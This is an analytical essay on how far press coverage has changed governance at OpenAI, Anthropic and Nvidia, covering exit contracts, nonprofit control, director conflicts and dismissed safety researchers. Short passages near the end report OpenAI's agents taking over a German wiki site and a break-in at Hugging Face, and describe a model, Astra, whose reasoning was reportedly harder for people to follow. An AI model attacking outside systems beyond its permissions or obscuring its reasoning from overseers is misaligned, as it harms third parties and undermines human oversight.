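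The press monitors companies poorly when it depends on those it covers. *Who Captures the Power of the Pen?* (You, Zhang and Zhang, 2018) compared state-controlled and market-oriented news media in China. The market-oriented media were more critical and more accurate, and only their articles had a significant effect on how companies were run. A reporter who wants an interview is in a very different position from one who works for the state, but both have a reason to leave things out.

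Friendly profiles can make a founder harder to dismiss, because directors must then justify the decision to a public that has read only praise. Companies help create this reputation. Yoon, Gamache and colleagues argue that when a company features a new chief executive prominently in its press releases and social media, the executive may gain higher pay, more outside board seats and a more secure job. If the executive later clashes with the board, the company will already have promoted one side of the dispute.

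Companies can also respond to criticism with largely symbolic changes. Michael Bednar's *Watchdog or lapdog?* describes changes of this kind to board independence, which protected managers' interests but still won favourable coverage. A company might, for example, appoint directors who meet a formal test of independence but are close to the chief executive. Most reporters can quickly check a director's job title, but finding out about old friendships can take weeks.

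An AI company can easily announce a new safety committee or a distinguished director, and journalists can easily report it. A board decision to delay a profitable release or overrule the chief executive would be much better evidence that the board's conduct had changed, but companies seldom publish such information.

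## What press coverage has changed at AI companies

When an AI company changes course after a critical article, it may be responding to the article, to an official or to a deadline. Knowing the dates and who had the authority to act helps separate these causes. The table covers five cases at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, with the chipmaker Nvidia for comparison.

| What became public | What changed | How soon | Who made the change |
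|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit contracts, May 2024 | OpenAI withdrew the disputed terms | Six days | Executives |
| OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, December 2024 | The nonprofit kept control | Just over four months | The nonprofit's board, while two attorneys general reviewed the plan |
| Larry Summers's emails with Jeffrey Epstein, November 2025 | Summers left OpenAI's boards | About a week | Summers |
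| Altman's candour and outside investments, 2025–26 | Nothing on the boards | – | – |
| OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026 | Nothing on the boards | – | – |
| A statement calling Anthropic unsafe, November 2026 | Nothing known by early December | – | – |
| Jensen Huang's personal conduct, November 2026 | Huang left Nvidia, then returned | Four days after he spoke to staff, then eleven more | Huang, then Nvidia's board |

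### Exit contracts that bought silence

On May 17, 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. According to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), people who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned and which could be worth millions of dollars. Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post.

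Vox published documents on May 22 that made this harder to believe. Business Insider pointed to incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023. Another document, signed by Jason Kwon, required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose any vested units. Altman may have signed without reading the clause. But according to a Vox extract posted by Hasnain, Kwon had admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

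Executives faced questions at a staff meeting that day. On May 23 OpenAI removed the language from its exit contracts and told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. OpenAI also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

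This is the clearest success for the press in the table. The provision had been in place for five years under the board's oversight, and the managers who noticed it had not withdrawn it. Without the publicity, they might eventually have dropped it for employees who left later, but they would have had much less reason to release people who had already left. There is no public sign that the directors ordered the change, and OpenAI gave up little by making it, since by Altman's account the company had never used the clause.

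OpenAI probably made later criticism easier when it released former employees from their exit terms. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that in an accompanying declaration, Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known of the exit terms. It isn't clear how many of the twelve had signed the old contracts, but without the release, anyone who had would have risked a lot of money by joining the brief.

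### The decision to keep nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to oppose the plan, and former employees and other critics appealed to the attorneys general of both California and Delaware. One public letter argued that OpenAI had not explained how the change would serve its founding purpose (ProMarket, 2025). At the end of April a federal judge dismissed some of Musk's claims against OpenAI but let others go to trial.

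On May 5, OpenAI's board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor wrote that the board decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). California's office said the same day that its review was continuing (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*).

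Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions" and that powerful detractors, including Musk, had spread a false story about the company for commercial reasons. The attorneys general had so much influence because OpenAI needed a restructuring that neither state would fight in court. According to the same letter, many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's unusual structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing it soon.

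OpenAI had announced the plan itself, so the attorneys general didn't need the press to tell them about it. Coverage probably helped by making it embarrassing for two elected officials to let the plan through quietly. The petitions, the lawsuit and the articles came at around the same time, so nobody outside those offices can say how much each contributed. The reversal would have been far less likely if the officials had lacked the power to sue.

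The campaign's gains were also limited. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, but Taylor told reporters on the day of the announcement that the first appointees would probably be the nonprofit's own directors. The concession doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI's fundraising much either. Altman said a "fully normal company" might find it easier to raise money, but that the new structure easily met OpenAI's needs.

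### Two departures over personal conduct

Larry Summers resigned from OpenAI's boards on November 19, 2025. The week before, a U.S. House committee had released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein among documents from Epstein's estate. Summers said on November 17 that he was "deeply ashamed" of the relationship. Hutchinson (2025), in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*, notes that no Epstein survivor has accused Summers of wrongdoing and that nothing in the public record suggests he took part in Epstein's crimes.

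Because Summers resigned, the board never had to vote on removing him, and it said it respected his decision. The emails did not concern OpenAI. Summers had helped oversee the review of Altman's dismissal (Fortune, 2025), but his resignation did not reopen that review. OpenAI added no new directors until July 2026. Press coverage of a director's private life can evidently end a directorship quickly, but in this case it left the same people in control, with one fewer outsider among them.

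Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told employees on November 8, 2026 that he had been unfaithful to his wife, after reports about his relationships with at least two women. American intelligence had linked one of them to the Chinese intelligence services, according to Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* (2026), but China's government denied this. Huang resigned as chief executive and as a director on November 12. He co-founded the company in 1993 but owned less than 4 percent of it, so he lacked the voting control that protects some founders.

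The publicity then began to work in Huang's favour. More than 100,000 people, including Shopify's chief executive, signed an open letter asking for his return, and President Trump said on November 16 that he "would not mind" Huang coming back. The next day Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026) notes that the board unanimously reinstated him six days later, while the investigation into his departure was still under way.

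The board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour. It had also heard from unnamed senior government officials and concluded that his return posed no risk to national security. Nvidia's shares rose by more than a quarter before the market opened that morning. The board was independent, with no controlling owner, and had the formal power to keep Huang out, but it gave way when investors, the industry and the government wanted him back, much as OpenAI's directors had done in 2023.

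Some changes outlasted the crisis. Jones, whom the board made chair when Huang left, is still chair. A new committee of independent directors oversees export controls and national security, and a new chief compliance officer will report to the nominating committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). These checks are useful, but officials were also pressing Nvidia at the time. On the day Huang resigned, three House committee chairs asked to interview him, and California sent the company a subpoena a week later.

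### Altman's candour and investments

Reporters have written about Altman's honesty and outside investments for much longer, with less effect on his position. In June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs collected many of the allegations in "The OpenAI Files", which Nolan (2025) covered for Fortune. The following April, the Wall Street Journal examined his investments in detail.

Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a fusion company in which he was already one of the largest shareholders. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, which carried the Journal's report, says that some employees avoided an internal channel discussing the proposal because they feared their messages would end up in court. OpenAI refused to invest, but it signed an agreement giving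 it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion used that agreement to attract other investors.

The refusal came before the article and shows that somebody inside OpenAI was able to say no. But the public can't tell how the company handles such conflicts, because the board has never published the stronger policy it adopted after the 2023 crisis.

In May 2026, Musk's lawyers showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in Helion, according to Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian account of a Reuters report. Altman testified that he had stayed out of both sides of a 2024 agreement between OpenAI and Helion.

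After the press coverage, the House Oversight Committee asked Altman how OpenAI prevents conflicts of interest, and ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the company's filings before it sells shares to the public. None of these officials can remove a director. Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the board and from his job, but the jury decided that he had sued too late.

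Altman still sits on both boards. Taylor has publicly praised him as "uniquely qualified", although the Journal reported that some shareholders had privately suggested Taylor as his successor. Most of the directors who could vote Altman out joined after the 2023 crisis, knowing what the previous board had said about his candour, so another article about it may tell them little they haven't already considered.

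Some directors also have financial interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, Altman and Greg Brockman all held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when it signed a contract with OpenAI that OpenAI Report Card values at $20 billion. D'Angelo's shares make him a less convincing judge of a colleague's investments, though they don't show that he acted improperly. A stock market listing would probably reveal more than further reporting, because public companies must disclose significant deals in which their directors have a material interest.

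### The dismissed safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Press coverage seems to have contributed to the dismissals. In September, an article described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began an investigation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

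Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher. The three denied being the source of the article. A week after the dismissals, they said in an open letter that their outside contacts had taken place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

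OpenAI replied the next day. It normally keeps employment matters private, but the publicity at least led it to explain the dismissals publicly. The company said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but didn't describe it.

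*OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express) reports that the researchers had addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. This was sensible because directors could check whether anyone on the board had known about the outside contacts. There is no public sign that the board or the committee reviewed the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman at the end of October, asking him to protect whistleblowers. Their party was in the minority, so they could not compel an answer.

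The case also shows the legal risk that the press's sources take. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post on X by Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who wrote that California law protects employees who report concerns to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private organisations or reporters. Reporters can often learn about safety problems only from employees who talk to them without that protection. If a company dismisses people over a leak, the next leak becomes less likely, even if its safety problems continue.

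On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. The agreements met part of what the dismissed researchers had asked for, but Altman had already promised embedded evaluators on September 12, before the dismissals. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

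### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers criticised it for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing the same month as the statement. By early December there was no known change to its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

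Less than three weeks is too little time to judge. The trustees have taken many months to fill seats in the past, so a prompt response would have been unusual even if the statement had convinced them. The statement also gave them little new information, since Anthropic had changed its policy publicly. The trustees could still answer the criticism by choosing an AI safety specialist for the empty board seat, if the nominating committee agreed.

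### Evidence that formal oversight had missed

The exit contracts are the best example of reporters finding something that OpenAI's own oversight had missed. Congress and a court first made Summers's emails and the list of Altman's investments public, and the press then spread them. Outsiders without official powers have also found evidence that officials later used.

OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site in one of the incidents that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly knew about the takeover for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers exposed it, Nolan wrote. California's November 16 lawsuit mentions the wiki among at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Hugging Face also disclosed its own break-in before OpenAI did.

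California opened its investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's lawyers dismissed OpenAI's answers as mostly public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of letters. If that is accurate, the state had to rely heavily on what victims, researchers and OpenAI had published. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. It says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that California has singled it out for a problem every major developer has. No court has yet tested the allegations.

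The suit may influence OpenAI's directors more than the articles did. It names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so both boards have a legal reason to examine how the company tests its models, and the judge can order changes to the testing. The directors could have learned about the same incidents from the articles, but the articles had no legal force.

### Deadlines, other causes and missing cases

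Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board during the outcry over the Hugging Face break-in. The press coverage may help explain why OpenAI chose an outspoken safety researcher, but the company had to appoint someone anyway, because the restructuring agreements required a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026.

OpenAI's decision to slow its model training in August is similarly hard to credit to the press. According to Not For Private Gain, the company cited the break-in and a preliminary finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. These reasons would have given directors grounds to slow down even without press coverage.

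In the six AI company cases, the quickest changes were also the easiest for the company. OpenAI gave up a contract clause that it said it had never enforced, and Summers could resign without a vote. The largest concession, on nonprofit control, took months and involved officials who could go to court. Coverage alone did not lead directors to remove a manager or overrule one on a safety decision in any of the six cases.

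Five of these six well-known cases come from OpenAI, though, which has had an unusual number of leaks and angry former employees, and a trial that made internal messages public. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX also have critics, but there is no comparable record of what their directors knew and when. A sample of famous disputes may also leave out many forgotten articles that changed nothing, which would make the press look more effective than it is.

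The public record can also understate the effect of press coverage, because a company that drops a bad idea when a reporter calls has no reason to announce it. In the summer of 2025, Altman proposed that OpenAI buy or take a controlling stake in Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family's investment office held shares. When the Journal asked about the proposal that December, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active, and the public learned of the proposal only because the Journal published the story anyway. Altman had just told staff to set aside other projects and improve ChatGPT, which could explain the timing equally well, and the two companies were still discussing a smaller launch agreement in 2026.
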